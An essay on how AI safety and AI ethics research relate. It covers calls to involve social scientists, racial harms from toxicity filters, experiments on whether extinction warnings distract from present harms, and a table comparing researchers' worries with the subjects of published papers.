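*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, argues for bringing more disciplines into AI safety because some technical plans depend on facts about people. One such plan is debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges which is right. This works only if honest arguments tend to persuade judges more than misleading ones. Researchers can start to test this without advanced AI by having people play the debaters, but they need to know how to design experiments on people. Psychologists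 learn this as part of their training, while machine learning researchers seldom do.

In this proposal, social scientists help with a problem that safety researchers have already chosen. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson went further in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They argued that a system's safety depends on the organisations and people around it as well as on its design, and that technologists alone should not decide which risks count.

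Developers use toxicity filters to remove abusive language, but several papers in Silva and Oduro's sample report that these filters and related methods harm racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. A filter might, for instance, treat harmless remarks in that dialect as offensive. Although the harm comes from a safety measure, the researchers described it as a matter of ethics. Of the 254 papers that Silva and Oduro found with a focus on race, only three described racial harm in the language of safety, so a developer who read only safety research could easily miss the problem.

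Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also give a practical reason to define AI safety more broadly. If the public thinks AI safety is only about extinction, people who doubt that danger may oppose safety measures in general. This is plausible, but they did not test it in their review.

The main counter-argument is that some dangers need specialised technical work, however many people take part in the discussion. Finding out whether a model is hiding its aims requires knowing how to analyse the model or design a test that it cannot recognise. A broader definition of AI safety could also hide a shortage of such work. If funders include research on blurred images, the total can grow quickly while very few people study how to keep control of advanced systems. Roytburg and Miller describe a related complaint that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" in AI ethics may be too vague for an engineer to act on. Gyevnár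 and Kasirzadeh also accept that merging the communities could weaken approaches that benefit from developing separately.

These are good reasons not to require a social scientist on every safety project, but weaker reasons to let technical researchers choose the problems alone. People who cannot analyse a neural network can still know which failures would hurt them, and a technical team can then test for those failures.

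Less has changed since 2019 than Irving and Askell might have hoped. Studies of people still appear in only about 1% of the safety papers that Silva and Oduro examined, although psychologists may publish relevant work elsewhere. The fields now share a professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but Roytburg and Miller note that even its call for papers put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Most of the leading AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out when a company will add safeguards or stop, still concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Silva and Oduro found two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework requires an ethics committee review if a system could discriminate unlawfully at scale, and Cohere's covers discriminatory results in ordinary use.

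### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics of AI safety often argue that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm that AI already does. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in three online experiments, published in 2025. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain took part, according to the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*. Some read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits.

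The headlines about catastrophe made people more afraid of catastrophe but did not distract them from present harms. In all the experiments, participants worried more about problems such as biased decisions and lost jobs than about the end of humanity. This is good evidence against a simple version of the critics' claim, at least in the short term. Years of news coverage could have a different effect from a few headlines.

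The experiments cannot settle the question for research money. A person can become more worried about extinction without becoming less worried about discrimination, but a foundation cannot spend the same million dollars on both.

Even so, new money for safety research does not always take resources from other work. Research on discrimination loses nothing when a donor who cares only about extinction pays for a new institute, but it does lose when a university with one post to fill chooses a safety researcher over a fairness researcher. Finding out which is more common would require tracing grants and appointments, which none of these publication studies did.

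Paper counts are indirect evidence of whether safety research displaces ethics research. At Silva and Oduro's ten conferences, ethics grew from 4.6% of papers in 2020 to 6.0% in 2025, calculated from their counts, while safety's share grew about thirteenfold. Safety research clearly did not drive ethics research out, though ethics research might have grown faster without it. Displacement seems more likely at the companies Strauss and colleagues studied, where attention to bias declined as the companies concentrated on alignment and testing. But competition to sell chatbots might have led these companies to make the same change even if nobody had worried about extinction.

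### Whether the papers match researchers' worries

Researchers who worry about one danger but publish mostly on another may seem to be neglecting the first. The table compares the worries reported to O'Donovan and colleagues with the subjects of Silva and Oduro's 6,408 safety and ethics papers. The shares of papers are calculated from their counts.

| Subject | Named as greatest worry | Share of papers |
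|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | 4.5% | 27.7% |
| Privacy | 4.0% | 14.8% |
| Models that nobody can explain | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| Jobs and labour | 7.1% | 0.9% |

The differences are large, but the categories do not match exactly. The papers on labour include research on the people who label data for AI companies as well as any on unemployment. Silva and Oduro's scheme also has no separate category for the centralisation of power, which ranked high among the Delphi panel's concerns, so research on it may be hidden in other categories.

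Much of the missing research may be published elsewhere. Economists, for example, study AI's effect on jobs but publish mainly in economics journals, which the sample does not cover. Paper counts also measure effort poorly, because a year of interviews and a small improvement to an algorithm can each produce one paper.

People who worry about a risk do not always want more research on it. Someone who fears that criminals will misuse AI may think that the police need more staff and that another paper would achieve little. Researchers may also worry less about bias because so many people already study it, in which case the research would have partly caused the mismatch.

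Researchers who ask for more work on a subject may mean different things by it. In a survey described in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), 68% of machine learning researchers said the field should prioritize AI safety more. The questionnaire defined safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. More papers on noisy data would have satisfied some respondents, while others may have wanted research on losing control of AI.

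Showing that a field neglects misinformation requires evidence that another study of misinformation would do more good than another study of bias. Funders are better placed to find this evidence than people who count papers, because funders also see the proposals they reject. If the best rejected proposals on misinformation were regularly stronger than the weakest funded ones on bias, that would be much better evidence of neglect than the figures in the table.
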